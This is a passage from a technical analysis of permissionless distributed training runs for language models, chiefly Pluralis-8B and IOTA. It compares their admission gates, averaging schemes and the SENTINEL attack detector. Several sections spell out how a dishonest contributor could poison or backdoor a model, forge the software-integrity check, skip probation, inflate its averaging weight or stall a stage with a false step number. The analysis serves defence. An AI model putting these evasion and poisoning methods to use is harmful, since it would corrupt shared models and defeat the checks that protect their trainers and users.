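In 2026 Macrocosmos trained the largest IOTA model, Orion-100B, without outside participants. It used 48 rented A100s in five data centers in the United States. The model had 100 billion weights, split into 16 sections that each ran on three GPUs. The company stopped after about two days and 1.1 billion tokens, a thousandth of what Covenant-72B used, because it only wanted to show that the system worked at this size. A few machines took much longer than the others to upload their weights, but training continued. Cruz lists permissionless participation among the next steps.

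The run's timings allow a rough estimate of how long duplicated averaging takes. Each cycle had about 100 minutes of training and 22 minutes of synchronization. With three miners per section, duplication raises traffic from 3.33*W* to 4.67*W*. If Orion-100B used the primer's method and synchronization time was proportional to traffic, duplication took about 6 of the 22 minutes, or 5 percent of the cycle. Training longer between synchronizations would reduce that share.

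Macrocosmos also buys the GPUs for some other runs. Its *Auditor Payout System* lets anyone see why the company chose a particular machine and what it paid, so outsiders can audit the purchases but not the training.

On 3 June 2026, a run called consts-v0 began on machines owned by outside participants. TAO Daily's *128 Strangers, 5 Minutes, 5 TAO, One Model* reported that 128 machines, each with a different owner, had started training a model with 3 billion weights, split into seven sections, with a target of 50 billion tokens. The article lists CLASP and duplicated averaging among IOTA's features, but its descriptions follow the primer and do not show that CLASP was running. It appeared just after the run started, so it could not report whether anyone cheated or how the model turned out.

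## Pluralis-8B: an admission gate and operator-run averaging

Pluralis, like Macrocosmos, splits one model among many machines so that people with a single GPU can help train it. From 14 May to 23 June 2026, the company trained Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion weights, on 500 billion tokens of educational web text. Outside participants, whom Pluralis calls contributors, connected 330 nodes over the 40 days. The run used a system called Agora. According to its technical report, also titled *Agora*, the system had an elaborate admission gate for newcomers and reserved the most sensitive jobs for Pluralis' own machines. The report describes no test of whether the contributors' work was correct.

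Agora's predecessor was Node0, a run in September 2025. Pluralis counted 303 active participants, who helped train a model with 7.5 billion weights on 36 billion tokens in just over three weeks. Node0's software grew out of Hivemind, the library from the volunteer runs of 2021. The nodes did the averaging themselves, each handling a share of the numbers. If a node dropped out halfway, its share went unaveraged. This happened often, and some nodes averaged with only a tenth of their peers. Many of the changes in Agora were meant to keep such failures from spreading.

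### Who held which part of the model

Pluralis cut the model's 32 layers into seven stages and opened only the five middle ones to contributors:

| Stage | Layers | Pluralis nodes | Contributor nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| Each of the five middle stages | 4 | 4 | about 12 |
| Last | 6 | 16 | 0 |
| All seven | 32 | 44 | about 60 |

Every node in a stage holds a copy of that stage's layers. For each passage of text, a separate program called a trainer, which needs no GPU, picks one node per stage, carries the activations forward from node to node and then carries the gradients back along the same route. About 745 trainers ran at once. Pluralis appears to have operated all of them, since it stopped and restarted them centrally to give them new text.

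The nodes within a stage keep their copies similar by averaging their weights. Each node takes its own optimizer steps, and every 20 steps the stage averages a different 5 percent of its weights while training continues, so any given weight is due for averaging once every 400 steps. A contributor could therefore harm the model through the activations and gradients it returned to the trainers or through the weights it submitted for averaging.

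### The admission gate

Every newcomer had to apply to the Authorizer, a program on Pluralis' servers that could make four kinds of check. The first was whether the node was capable enough. It needed at least 24 gigabytes of GPU memory, 80 gigabytes of RAM, a download speed of 200 megabits per second and a network delay of no more than 80 milliseconds. Its GPU also had to be on a list of consumer and workstation models plus one data-center card, the L40S. Pluralis left out more powerful data-center GPUs to show that it could do without them.

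The Authorizer also checked that the node was running unmodified software and that other nodes could reach it over the internet. Finally, the node had to prove its identity, so that Pluralis could later bar either the machine or its owner. In the earlier run, this required a Hugging Face access token and a key file that the software generated, and an email address was optional, according to the setup guide for Pluralis' *Node0*. If Pluralis-8B used similar accounts, the identity check did little against a Sybil attack.

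An admitted node received a signed credential, much like sahajBERT's passes, and nodes checked one another's credentials whenever they connected. The credentials were short-lived, so Pluralis could expel a node by refusing to renew its credential, though the node would keep access until the old one expired.

The Authorizer let newcomers in gradually and capped the run at 60 contributors at a time. Nodes found one another through a shared directory like Hivemind's, and each arrival forced the directory to reorganize. Newcomers downloaded their part of the model while they waited. The Authorizer also chose each newcomer's stage, to keep any one stage from falling behind. This improved security too, because a party with several nodes could not choose to put them all in the same stage.

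### What a check of the software can prove

*Agora* presents the software check as protection against participants who might corrupt gradients or poison the model, but does not explain how it works. According to the Node0 guide, a node failed verification if its owner had edited the downloaded code or fetched a newer version without reinstalling it. This suggests that the client took a fingerprint of its own files and the Authorizer compared it with the official version's.

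Such a fingerprint proves that the machine has access to a clean copy of the software, but not that it is training with that copy. The code is public, so an owner could work out the expected answer and have an altered program send it. The owner could also leave Pluralis' files untouched and alter PyTorch, the library that does the arithmetic, or switch programs after admission. To rule this out, the Authorizer would need evidence that the owner cannot forge. Some server hardware can sign a record of the software it has started, but the run's technical report doesn't mention any such feature.

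After Node0, Pluralis called the check "a weak form of verification" and wrote that checks on each stage should eventually supplement it. Pluralis' *Overview*, an undated page of Agora's documentation, still lists defense against hostile participants as future work, "not yet implemented".

The check still catches outdated software and discourages casual tampering. Contributors to Pluralis-8B also had less reason to cheat than Bittensor's miners, since the Pluralis-8B contributors competed for places on a leaderboard and the technical report mentions no payment. But several of the run's other protections also depended on the client software, so anyone who got past this check could disable those too.

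### Seven hours of probation

A contributor started by downloading a saved copy of its stage, which Pluralis refreshed every 500 steps. The copy was usually out of date by the time the download finished, and a node that joined the average with old weights would have set back the other nodes' weights. A newcomer more than three steps behind therefore went through two phases.

For the first 400 steps, the node received the averaged weights but did not train or contribute anything. This was just long enough for the stage to average every weight once. For the next 100 steps, the node trained on real text, but its weights were still excluded from the average. This gave AdamW time to rebuild its two running averages. The slower one keeps 95 percent of its old value at each step, so after 100 steps only 0.6 percent of the outdated starting value remained. At about 50 seconds per step, the two phases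 together took seven hours. Pluralis saw no significant jumps in error or gradients when new nodes finished both phases.

BTARD's probation period tests honesty, because other nodes recompute the newcomer's gradients. In Agora, the newcomer only had to complete its averaging rounds on time, so a saboteur could pass by waiting. It could also start doing damage before its probation ended. During the second phase, trainers sent the newcomer's activations to the next stage, whose nodes learned from them, so false activations could affect other stages after five and a half hours.

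An altered client might have been able to skip probation. In the published algorithm, the newcomer's own software decides whether it needs probation and, if so, sets its weight in the average to zero. After probation, a node's weight is the number of text samples it has processed since the last round, as counted by the node itself. If 15 nodes in a stage each report 100 samples and an attacker reports 1,500, the attacker's contribution gets half the total weight. Pluralis could have compared these counts with the trainers' records of what they had sent to each node, but *Agora* does not mention such a comparison.

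The rule for removing unreliable nodes had the same weakness. A node shut itself down if it failed two of its last three averaging rounds, had a GPU error, produced an invalid number in its gradients or lost its connection. This suited honest owners, whose machines Pluralis could not control, but a saboteur could delete the rule. Pluralis would then have had to notice the problem and refuse to renew the node's credential.

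A false step number might have caused more trouble. Each node publishes its current step in the shared directory, and the highest number in a stage is treated as the stage's current step. According to Pluralis' *Fault Tolerance*, a node that falls too far behind goes back on probation, during which trainers at first send it no text. One node that announced a much later step could therefore put all the others in its stage on probation at once, and an empty stage stops the whole run. The published algorithm has no safeguard against this, though the software may have one.

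Pluralis prevented contributors from forging the loss curve on the run's public dashboard. A program called the Health Monitor read training reports from the shared directory and accepted only those with a trainer's signature. It also compared the directory with the admission records to find nodes that were unauthorized or serving the wrong stage. But contributors' own software reported their GPU use and gradients, and the authenticated connection showed only who had sent those figures, not whether they were true.

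### Why only Pluralis nodes did the averaging

In each middle stage, the four Pluralis nodes divided the averaging among themselves. Contributors sent their weights to these nodes and received the results. Pluralis chose this arrangement for reliability, because if contributors had done the averaging, one that dropped out halfway through would have left its share unaveraged for the whole stage, as had happened in Node0. It also prevented contributors from falsifying an average, which IOTA and BTARD use extra checks to guard against.

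The arrangement did not protect the run from false weights. The Pluralis nodes calculated an ordinary weighted mean, which a single bad contributor can control. A better rule would have been fairly easy to add, because the nodes received every contributor's numbers separately and could have taken a median or limited each contributor's influence. They also held trusted copies of the same layers and could have rejected values that differed too much from their own.

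Pluralis would probably have noticed an enormous false value, because it monitored the run for exploding gradients and rising error. It could then have gone back to a checkpoint no more than 500 steps old. A small bias in every round, or a backdoor, would have been much harder to notice.

### How far the run was permissionless

Pluralis-8B was permissionless in that strangers could join without individual approval, but contributors had little control over the run. Pluralis operated the Authorizer, the trainers, the averaging and the checkpoint storage, and it trained the model alone for the first 5,000 steps. *Agora* acknowledges that "this run was not decentralized" and required specific Pluralis nodes, although it says earlier that no single entity orchestrates the cluster.

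Pluralis also supplied much of the computing power. Its live dashboard showed a share of 92 percent early in the run. A rough estimate for steps 20,000 to 30,000, based on figures in the technical report, is about 56 percent, with contributors supplying the rest. This assumes that Pluralis' 20 nodes in the middle stages were as fast as its nodes in the first and last stages, which were each rated at about 504 trillion operations per second.

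The company gives practical reasons for running the outer stages itself. Those stages ran on stable cloud machines with fast connections, and the last stage had the most work to do because it scored every word in the vocabulary and computed the error. Dolatabadi and colleagues, also at Pluralis, argue in their work on detecting attacks that the first and last layers need protection because they handle the users' data and the loss. Running the last stage itself also let the company prevent contributors from reporting false losses, as miners in IOTA's last section could.

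The contributors may not have been typical home users either. Gaming cards, the RTX 4090 and 5090, powered 55 percent of their nodes, but the median node had 504 gigabytes of system memory, many times what a gaming PC has. Many contributors were probably renting servers.

### What happened during the run

Far more people wanted to join than Pluralis could admit. The Authorizer accepted 695 of the 3,334,054 requests it received from 612 internet addresses. Most of the requests must have come from software that kept retrying. The Authorizer admitted 208 of the addresses at least once, after a median wait of 5.8 hours.

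The refusals provide almost no information about attackers. About 89 percent of them occurred because the run was full, and another 10.5 percent because the request was malformed. Fewer than 0.5 percent had any other cause, and the figures don't separate modified software from outdated software, unreachable machines and invalid access tokens. That could be as many as 16,700 requests, but a single honest user with an old version could have sent thousands of them. Successful tampering would not appear in these figures, because the Authorizer would have admitted the node.

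Contributors came and went constantly, with 669 arrivals and 607 departures. Near step 40,000, many left at once and the error rose, but it recovered within a few thousand steps, or a few days at most, without any action from Pluralis. The company does not know the cause but suggests that an owner may have withdrawn machines, or that a cloud provider or network may have failed. INTELLECT-1 had needed a checkpoint after a similar departure, but in Pluralis-8B, Pluralis ran four nodes in each middle stage that could keep the stage going even if every contributor left.

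Averaging rounds were often incomplete. In the stage Pluralis examined most closely, 99 to 100 percent of the weights reached the averaging nodes in a typical round, but results were frequently lost on the way back. In many rounds, at least one node received results from only three of the four averaging nodes. It then kept its own values for the missing quarter until those weights came up again 400 steps later. The nodes' copies of the weights drifted further apart around steps 10,000, 40,000 and 50,000 and came back together after the next successful rounds, with no measurable effect on the error. Pluralis measured this drift only on its own nodes, and the contributors' copies probably drifted further.

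*Agora* reports no attack and no participant expelled for sabotage. It calls the run "the most adversarial setting possible", but by this it means small GPUs and ordinary internet connections. As with INTELLECT-1, the lack of reported attacks is weak evidence that none occurred, because Pluralis had no test that would have revealed a subtle one.

The loss curve is only limited evidence that nothing slowed Pluralis-8B's learning. Pluralis trained a reference model on a dedicated cluster, using the same compression and averaging, and it reached a slightly lower loss than Pluralis-8B. But the reference run stopped after 27,000 of the 60,000 steps, so it cannot show whether anything slowed learning after that.

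### What openness cost in speed

After the first contributors joined, directory lookups from Pluralis' own nodes took 9 to 10 times as long, because machines with distant home connections now held some of the information or had to relay it. Averaging in the middle stages took up to 8 times as long. Neither delay stopped training, because the nodes averaged in the background, but both made nodes more likely to miss averaging rounds.

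The run processed about 170,000 tokens per second. Adjusted for the combined rated speed of the GPUs, this was 63 percent of a published figure for Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model of similar size, on a conventional cluster of H100s. Network delay and mixed hardware probably account for much of the gap. GPUs in the first and last stages were busy more than 80 percent of the time. The figure was 42 to 50 percent in the middle stages, where Pluralis kept spare capacity so that departures would not slow the run.

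Probation also used up contributors' time, since a node does no training in the first phase. If all 669 arrivals had completed that phase, they would have waited about 3,700 node-hours in total, or 8 percent of the time that 60 nodes could supply in the 34 days after the run opened. The true figure was probably lower, because some nodes left before finishing.

### How many missed rounds a run can tolerate

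Pluralis also tested the method on a model with about 1 billion weights, using 16 nodes in each of four stages. In one test, the fastest nodes processed about ten times as much text as the slowest, and about 87 nodes joined and 87 left. The model's error generally followed that of a stable run with equal nodes. In the hardest phase, 7 of 36 nodes with slow connections failed repeatedly and shut themselves down, and learning slowed until they were gone.

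In another test, the researchers made nodes hang or disconnect during averaging, at first in one round out of five and later in every round. Learning slowed most when fewer than about 85 percent of the expected nodes completed a round. After the last faulty nodes left, around step 14,000, the error began to fall faster again. The 85 percent threshold comes from a single run in which the type and rate of failure kept changing, so it is only a rough guide.

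These were tests of crash tolerance, in which faulty nodes failed to deliver numbers but none sent false ones. The results still show how an attacker could slow a run without sending bad data. In a stage with 16 nodes, participation drops below 85 percent when three miss a round.

The removal rule makes this harder to sustain. Node0 removed nodes only after two failures in a row, so an attacker could fail every second round indefinitely, and five such nodes among 16 would have cut average participation to 84 percent. The newer rule removes a node after two failures in three rounds, so an attacker can fail only every third round and needs eight of the roughly 12 contributor places in a stage for a similar effect. The calculation assumes that the attacker's software follows the rule or that Pluralis expels nodes that break it.

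### Detecting false activations

Two months before the run, Dolatabadi and colleagues at Pluralis had published SENTINEL, a method for catching contributors who send false activations or gradients. *Exploring the Robustness of Decentralized Training for Large Language Models* (2023) had earlier proposed repeating each stage's computation and comparing the results, which uses more GPU memory and slows training. SENTINEL was designed to avoid this repetition. It places trusted programs called verifiers between the stages to look for signals that differ from what the stage normally produces.

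A verifier keeps a running average *m* of the activations *h* from the *d* nodes in a stage:

$$m_t = \beta\, m_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,\frac{1}{d}\sum_{r=1}^{d} h_t^{(r)}$$

In the main experiments, β is 0.9 for activations. A second average, with a β of 0.8, follows the gradients. The verifier measures how far each new signal lies from the average in four ways, which include the mean absolute difference and the share of entries with the opposite sign. It then compares each distance with those it has recently seen from honest nodes:

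$$|\Gamma - q_2| \ge k\,(q_3 - q_1)$$

Here Γ is the new distance and *q*₂ is the median of the recent distances. A quarter of the recent distances lie below *q*₁, and three quarters lie below *q*₃. If *q*₁, *q*₂ and *q*₃ are 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and *k* is 1.5, its usual starting value, the verifier flags any distance of 0.7 or less, or 1.3 or more. A node that does no work and sends back the running average has a distance of 0, so the verifier flags it for being too close. The software adjusts *k* to keep false alarms rare.

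A node is banned immediately if its distance reaches 100 times the limit, and otherwise after five violations. It can clear a violation with 100 clean steps in a row. This protects honest nodes with temporary faults but lets an attacker misbehave occasionally without being banned. The verifier also warns later stages about a bad signal, so that they don't blame the honest nodes that received it.

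The main tests used a model with 0.6 billion weights on 128 workers, a quarter of them hostile in each stage that outsiders could serve:

| Attack | Attackers caught | Final error with SENTINEL | Final error without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.82 | 3.82 |
| Activations replaced with zeros | 100% | 3.81 | 11.76 |
| Activations from 100 steps earlier | 100% | 3.84 | 7.68 |
| Gradients reversed | 0% | 3.89 | 3.89 |
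| Signs of 1% of the gradient entries flipped | 0% | 3.99 | 3.98 |

SENTINEL caught the attacks that would have wrecked the model but missed every attacker in the last two rows. Gradients probably scatter around zero, so a reversed gradient would lie about as far from the average as an honest one. Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that undetected attacks do limited harm, and they prove a bound on that harm, which depends on the detection limit. Still, the increase in loss from 3.82 to 3.99 raises perplexity by about 19 percent, which is substantial for a training run that takes weeks of computing.

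SENTINEL also accused some honest workers. When attackers used a mixture of methods, the reported percentages are consistent with it catching 36 of 39 attackers and wrongly flagging 7 honest workers. In a test with a 1.2-billion-weight model, delayed activations led to about five false accusations for every three correct ones. On the largest model tested, which had 4 billion weights, SENTINEL caught 69 percent of the attackers, and the final error was 0.05 higher than without an attack.

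Pluralis-8B met most of the conditions SENTINEL requires. SENTINEL needs honest first and last stages, which Pluralis ran itself, and a warm-up period with only honest workers, which the first 5,000 steps would have provided. It also needs a trusted point through which all activations pass. Dolatabadi and colleagues had already built verifiers into trainers and tested them with 128 workers on rented Amazon machines, and training stayed on course despite the attacks.

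Even so, Pluralis apparently did not use SENTINEL in the public run. *Agora* mentions neither the method nor any other test of activations, although seven of SENTINEL's eight authors also worked on that report. Pluralis does not explain the omission, but one possible reason is that SENTINEL's main experiments used identical weights on all the nodes in a stage. In Pluralis-8B, the nodes' weights within a stage drifted apart between averaging rounds, so signals from honest nodes would have varied more and SENTINEL's limits might have had to be looser.

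SENTINEL would also have covered only one of the two ways a contributor could harm the model. A node could return correct activations and gradients to the trainers and still submit poisoned weights for averaging. Dolatabadi and colleagues leave that problem to robust aggregation. They showed that SENTINEL can run alongside Krum, but the attackers in that experiment tampered with activations and gradients, not the averaging. The paper also lists backdoors among the threats SENTINEL does not address.

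Pluralis' *What is Agora?* reports that the company's next run, in September 2026, tested an upgraded version of the system on a model called Pluralis-13B, using 62.4 billion tokens. Nodes now pass activations directly to one another instead of through centralized trainers. This makes training less dependent on Pluralis, but it also removes the easiest place to add verifiers, where the company could have inspected every activation. To use SENTINEL in the new design, Pluralis would have to route the traffic through trusted machines again or find a way for contributors to check one another.

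## The runs compared: reported attacks, costs in speed and protections left out

The six systems built since 2024 put their protections in different places, and each leaves something unprotected. In the table, "live" means the operator used a protection in a public run. "Partial" means the protection covered only some updates, or limited an attack without stopping it. "Designed" means the developers described it but gave no clear sign of having used it.

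| System | Who may join | Check on updates | Protection of the average | Duplicated work | On a blockchain | What remains central | Reported attacks and faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Live: sponsors who rent nodes through the operator | None | None | None | Nothing | Admission, software, member list | 4 of 12 nodes lost at once, slow links; no attacks |
| Psyche | Live: whitelist | Live: witnesses confirm arrival. Designed: comparison of results | Partial: signs limit the size of each step | Designed: some batches trained twice | Member list, phases, assignment of text | Whitelist | Single node failures; no attacks |
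| Templar-1B | Anyone who pays a fee | Partial: loss tests on five participants per round | Live: equal lengths, then signs | None | Registration, pay | Leading validator, cloud storage | Oversized updates (probably in an earlier test run), copying, idling |
| Covenant-72B | Anyone who pays a fee and has the hardware | Partial: loss tests on a sample | Live: scaling to the median length | None | Registration, pay | Leading validator, cloud storage | Unused updates, causes not separated; validator out of memory |
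| IOTA | Anyone, in the public runs | Partial: repeated work at launch, statistical tests later. Designed: CLASP | Designed: two miners average each piece | Partial: a sample of miners' work, at launch | Pay | Orchestrator | Overload and attacks in the first public run |
| Pluralis-8B | Live: admission gate, about 60 contributors at a time | Designed: SENTINEL | Partial: only Pluralis nodes average, using a plain mean | None | Nothing | Admission, routing, averaging, first and last layers | Mass departure, missed averaging rounds; no attacks |

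Most of the runs either restricted who could join or tested participants' updates, but not both. INTELLECT-1 and Psyche controlled who joined and had no working test of whether an update was correct. Templar-1B and Covenant-72B let strangers in and tested their updates. Pluralis-8B admitted strangers without testing their work, but kept the most sensitive jobs on its own machines.

Four of the systems use a blockchain, but only to record membership, assignments or pay, not to check the weights. All six have a central part that participants must trust. Whoever ran Templar-1B's leading validator or Pluralis' averaging nodes could have corrupted the model more easily than any participant could.

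### Detailed reports of crashes, brief mentions of attacks

The operators studied crashes and slow connections closely. Many of the 45 figures in *Agora* track faults. One shows the longest gap between the 2-megabyte pieces in which nodes sent their weights. Averaging rounds in Pluralis-8B often ran out of time. Pluralis concluded that dropped connections and departing nodes probably played a part, because slow uploads endangered a round only if the pieces arrived more than about 6.5 seconds apart, which rarely happened.

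In a test system, the company also crashed one, three and then five contributors in the middle of averaging, and more than 90 percent of the data still got through. *Agora* describes no similar test in which a node stayed connected and sent false numbers.

Other reports are just as incomplete about dishonest participants. INTELLECT-1's engineers give exchange times to the second but do not discuss dishonest sponsors. Lidin and colleagues write that scaling the updates in Templar-1B "significantly reduced the impact of byzantine peers", which implies that some were active, but they do not say how many. *Covenant-72B* counts unused updates without separating suspected copies from slow uploads. Pluralis-8B's admission figures group modified software with closed network ports and invalid access tokens.

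The wording can also make a plan look like a working protection. Nous Research's article on Psyche says in its main description that clients recompute other participants' results to detect malicious actors. It explains only near the end that nobody has a practical version of this check yet.

The two clearest accounts of attacks come from outside the technical reports on the runs. Learn Bittensor's profile of Templar describes the oversized updates on Christmas Day, and Cruz mentioned the attacks on IOTA's launch when writing about a later, more successful run. Nobody could have overlooked these attacks, because they disrupted whole networks.

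### Why there are so few reports of sabotage

Perhaps few people tried to attack these runs. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest completed runs over the internet had used about 1,000 times less computation than the largest models of the time, such as xAI's Grok 4. An attacker gains little from a backdoor in a model that hardly anyone uses. Participants who earn tokens also have a reason not to sabotage a run, since ruining it would probably lower the tokens' price.

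This probably accounts for much of the lack of sabotage, but it doesn't apply to free-riding, which benefits participants wherever checks are weak. It may also become less true, because the computation used in such runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, by Epoch AI's count, and future models could be more attractive targets. Epoch AI doubts that problems of trust will prevent larger runs, but its note on that judgment discusses only mixed and unreliable hardware, which is a matter of crash tolerance.

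Vetting participants may also have kept attackers out. The known attacks hit Templar and IOTA, which paid participants and let anyone join. INTELLECT-1 and Psyche reported no attacks, but neither had a test that would have caught subtle cheating. Vetting also can't explain why no attacks were reported on Pluralis-8B, since *Agora* thanks 176 node operators and says that Pluralis does not personally know many of them.

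The operators wrote nearly all of the reports themselves, and they had little reason to publish attacks because they needed to attract participants, investors or buyers for their tokens. They also had a legitimate reason to stay silent, since a detailed account of a successful attack would help the next attacker. Still, they could have published how many updates failed each check without revealing much that would help an attacker.

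Weak detection is the main limit on what the record of reported attacks can show. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that someone tried to plant a small bias in a particular run. If the operator would have noticed and reported such an attempt nine times out of ten, the lack of a report lowers that chance to 1.1 percent. If the operator would have noticed and reported one only one time in 20, the chance falls only to 9.5 percent. The real probabilities are unknown, but most of these runs were probably closer to the second case. Crashes are different because operators can detect a missing node within seconds.

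The finished models don't settle the question either. In the tests reported in *Covenant-72B*, Psyche's Consilience did worse than INTELLECT-1 on all seven benchmarks, although it used almost five times as much computation. On MMLU, a test with four possible answers per question, it scored 24.2 percent, about the same as guessing. Sabotage is an unlikely cause, since the run had a whitelist, and the low scores could be due to stopping early and training on text that Nous Research had not chosen to raise benchmark scores. But if a model can score this badly for ordinary reasons, a low score isn't enough to identify an attack, and a model that scores well could still have a backdoor.

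### Four kinds of cost

Operators measured waiting better than any other slowdown. INTELLECT-1's nodes sat idle during each exchange and whenever a new node joined. In Pluralis-8B's middle stages, the median node waited 139 milliseconds for each small batch and spent 276 milliseconds computing it. Fast GPUs on slow connections waited 1.5 to 1.9 times as long as they computed. Contributors with the longest network delays processed about 40 percent fewer batches than those with the shortest, though their GPUs also tended to be slower. Distance and crashes caused most of this waiting, so most of it would have occurred even if every participant had been honest.

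Protection against dishonesty shows up most in duplicated and discarded work. Templar-1B probably left more than 90 percent of its updates unused and Covenant-72B left 31 percent unused, while IOTA's design assigns two miners to average each piece of the model. Participants bear the cost of this work, because they have already paid for the electricity or the hardware rental.

Crash tolerance also leads to repeated work. Pluralis-8B's nodes kept nothing in memory between the forward and backward passes of a batch, which made them easy to replace. When the gradients came back, each node had to repeat the forward pass, which raised the total computation by about a third. Conventional training often repeats the forward pass too, to save memory, so Pluralis might have done the extra computation even in a data center.

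Newcomers on probation caused a smaller loss. In the second phase they processed real text, but this work did not count toward their stage's target for the step. Over the run, the stage with the most uncounted work fell 540 steps, or 0.9 percent of the total, behind the stage with the least.

The operator or the validators provide the computing for checks. Repeating a participant's work takes as much computing as the original, but a loss test takes much less because it needs no backward passes. Gauntlet measures the error on two batches before and after the update, which takes four forward passes. If each pass covered a tenth as much text as a participant's training batch, testing five participants would take about two thirds of the computing that one participant used. Neither *Covenant-72B* nor the Templar-1B report states how much computing the validators used.

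Entry rules shut out people who never appear in the training figures. Of the 612 internet addresses that asked to join Pluralis-8B, 404 never got in, and half of those gave up within eight minutes. Turning them away probably did not slow the run much, because the last stage, which ran only on Pluralis' machines, limited the speed of all the others. The company decided against enlarging that stage because more copies of the same layers would have drifted further apart, so more contributors in the middle stages would mostly have added idle GPUs. For Covenant-72B, the price of eight B200s kept most people from applying.

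### Why utilization figures cannot be ranked

Operators use "utilization" and "efficiency" for different things. Pluralis-8B alone has three figures:

| Run | Published figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 83.0% | Training time as a share of a normal round |
| Covenant-72B | 94.5% | The fixed training window as a share of a round |
| Pluralis-8B | 54.4% | Share of time in which the GPUs were busy |
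| Pluralis-8B | 24.2% | Arithmetic done as a share of the GPUs' rated speed |
| Pluralis-8B | 63% | Tokens per unit of rated computing power, compared with a cluster of H100s |

Sources differ on how long INTELLECT-1's exchanges took. The INTELLECT-1 report gives a median of 469 seconds, or 7.8 minutes. Epoch AI rounds this to 7 minutes, and *Covenant-72B* gives 8.3. With 38 minutes of training per round, these times imply utilization of 83.0, 84.4 and 82.1 percent, respectively.

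The interval between exchanges matters much more. INTELLECT-1's nodes trained for 100 steps between exchanges and Covenant-72B's for 30. With their intervals swapped, INTELLECT-1's utilization would have been about 59 percent and Covenant-72B's about 98 percent. An operator can raise utilization by letting nodes communicate less often, but this usually makes learning less efficient.

Comparing the runs by the share of their hardware's rated speed they achieved can reverse the order. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so Covenant-72B's 1.1 trillion tokens required about 4.8 × 10²³ operations. If each participant had eight B200s, rated at 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second each, the nodes whose updates entered the model worked at about 20 percent of their rated speed. The figure falls to about 14 percent if every node that submitted an update is counted. The comparable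 figure for Pluralis-8B is 24.2 percent, although it covers only a stable part of the run. The estimate for Covenant-72B is rough, but it shows that large losses of speed can go uncounted within a fixed training window.

### Why nobody used medians or Krum

The runs kept some form of average for different reasons. A median was impractical for INTELLECT-1 because its ring passed along partial sums, and for Templar-1B and Covenant-72B because their compressed updates were mostly zeros.

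Krum, which picks the update closest to its neighbors, has a different problem with compressed updates. Covenant-72B's participants each sent 64 numbers from every block of 4,096. Two participants who chose at random would share on average one position per block, so their updates would point in almost unrelated directions. If both updates have length 1, the squared distance between them is about 2, but the squared distance from either one to an empty update is 1, so Krum would choose the participant who sent nothing.

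Real updates overlap more than random ones because everyone is training the same model, but Krum still picks the empty update as long as the cosine similarity between honest updates is below one half. An operator could prevent this by rejecting empty updates and scaling the rest to the same length. Basic Krum would still discard all but one of about 17 updates. Blanchard and colleagues also described a version that discards fewer by averaging several of the closest updates.

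Pluralis-8B did not have to deal with partial sums or mostly empty updates. Its averaging nodes added each 2-megabyte piece to a running total as it arrived. To take a median instead, they would have had to hold 16 versions of a piece at once (32 megabytes) and either wait for the slowest sender or leave it out. *Agora* does not explain why Pluralis kept the plain mean.

Dolatabadi and colleagues measured how robust aggregation affected the quality of a model with 0.6 billion weights. During training, three of the eight nodes in each attacked stage sent false activations or gradients. With SENTINEL running, the final error was 3.827 with ordinary averaging, 3.873 with Krum and 3.883 with Bulyan, a related method. Perplexity was therefore about 5 percent higher with Krum and 6 percent higher with Bulyan than with averaging. The researchers do not consider the effect significant, but when they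 repeated two other experiments with five random seeds, the error typically varied by less than 0.01. SENTINEL also caught fewer attackers in the Krum and Bulyan runs, which may explain part of the gap.

### Secure aggregation would hide the evidence

Secure aggregation, a common privacy protection in federated learning, lets a server compute the sum of participants' updates without seeing any individual update. Suppose two participants have the values 5 and 7 and secretly agree on the random number 100. The first adds it and sends 105, and the second subtracts it and sends −93. Neither message reveals the original value, but the two messages still add up to 12.

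Masking the updates would have disabled most of the checks in these runs. A validator can't measure how much an update improves the model if it receives only random-looking numbers. In the earlier example with 14 nodes, the attacker's −14.13 would look like any other masked value, and the server could detect only that the total was wrong. Cryptographers can add proofs that a hidden update stays within a length limit, but a loss test requires the update itself. Masks also make crashes harder to handle, because when a node drops out before the sum is complete, the remaining nodes must recover its random numbers.

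The operators had little to gain from hiding updates because most of these runs used public web text, not private data from hospitals or phones. Templar-1B and Covenant-72B let everyone on the network read every update.

### Verde and other ways of repeating work

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the company Gensyn, proposed a less computationally demanding way to settle disputes about repeated work. Two or more providers do the same job, and if their results agree, the client accepts them. If the results differ, a referee finds the first operation where the calculations diverged and repeats only that one. The client gets the right answer as long as at least one provider is honest.

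The referee finds the faulty step by repeatedly halving the range of steps it searches. In a job with 30 training steps, like one round of Covenant-72B, it first compares the hashes of the two providers' results after step 15. If they match, the fault is in the second half, and otherwise it is in the first. Five comparisons are enough to find the step. The referee then searches within that step in a similar way until it reaches a single operation, such as one matrix multiplication. Verde's referee needs far less computing than BTARD, which handles an accusation by having every node recompute a whole gradient.

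However, the providers still do all the work twice. Two accounts with the same owner could also submit the same false result without causing a dispute. If an attacker held 6 of 24 nodes and the operator paired nodes at random, the attacker would control both nodes in about 5 percent of pairs.

Verde also requires honest results to match exactly. Its developers wrote software that fixes the order of arithmetic operations on different GPUs to avoid the rounding differences that troubled Psyche's developers. All participants would have to use that software and the same settings, which is why Lidin and colleagues set Verde aside, along with proof of learning, an older method in which a verifier repeats selected parts of a training run.

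Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that when a model is split by layers, verification based on checkpoints is ineffective against false activations. INTELLECT-1 finished three months before the Verde paper appeared, so it could not have used Verde.

### Trusted hardware and cryptographic proofs

Some data-center GPUs, including the H100 and B200, have a protected mode in which the hardware can sign a statement about its own state. Together with a similar feature in the server's processor, this can show a remote operator which software is running. Such a check would have been much stronger than the software check in Pluralis-8B. But 55 percent of the contributor nodes in Pluralis-8B had gaming GPUs, which lack this mode, so requiring it would have excluded many of the people Pluralis had designed the run for.

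INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B used suitable GPUs. In Covenant-72B, requiring everyone to run approved software would have conflicted with the freedom to improve it. INTELLECT-1 had no such conflict, but its report does not discuss the option. Operators would also have to trust the chip's manufacturer and assume that owners with physical access to the machines could not break the protection.

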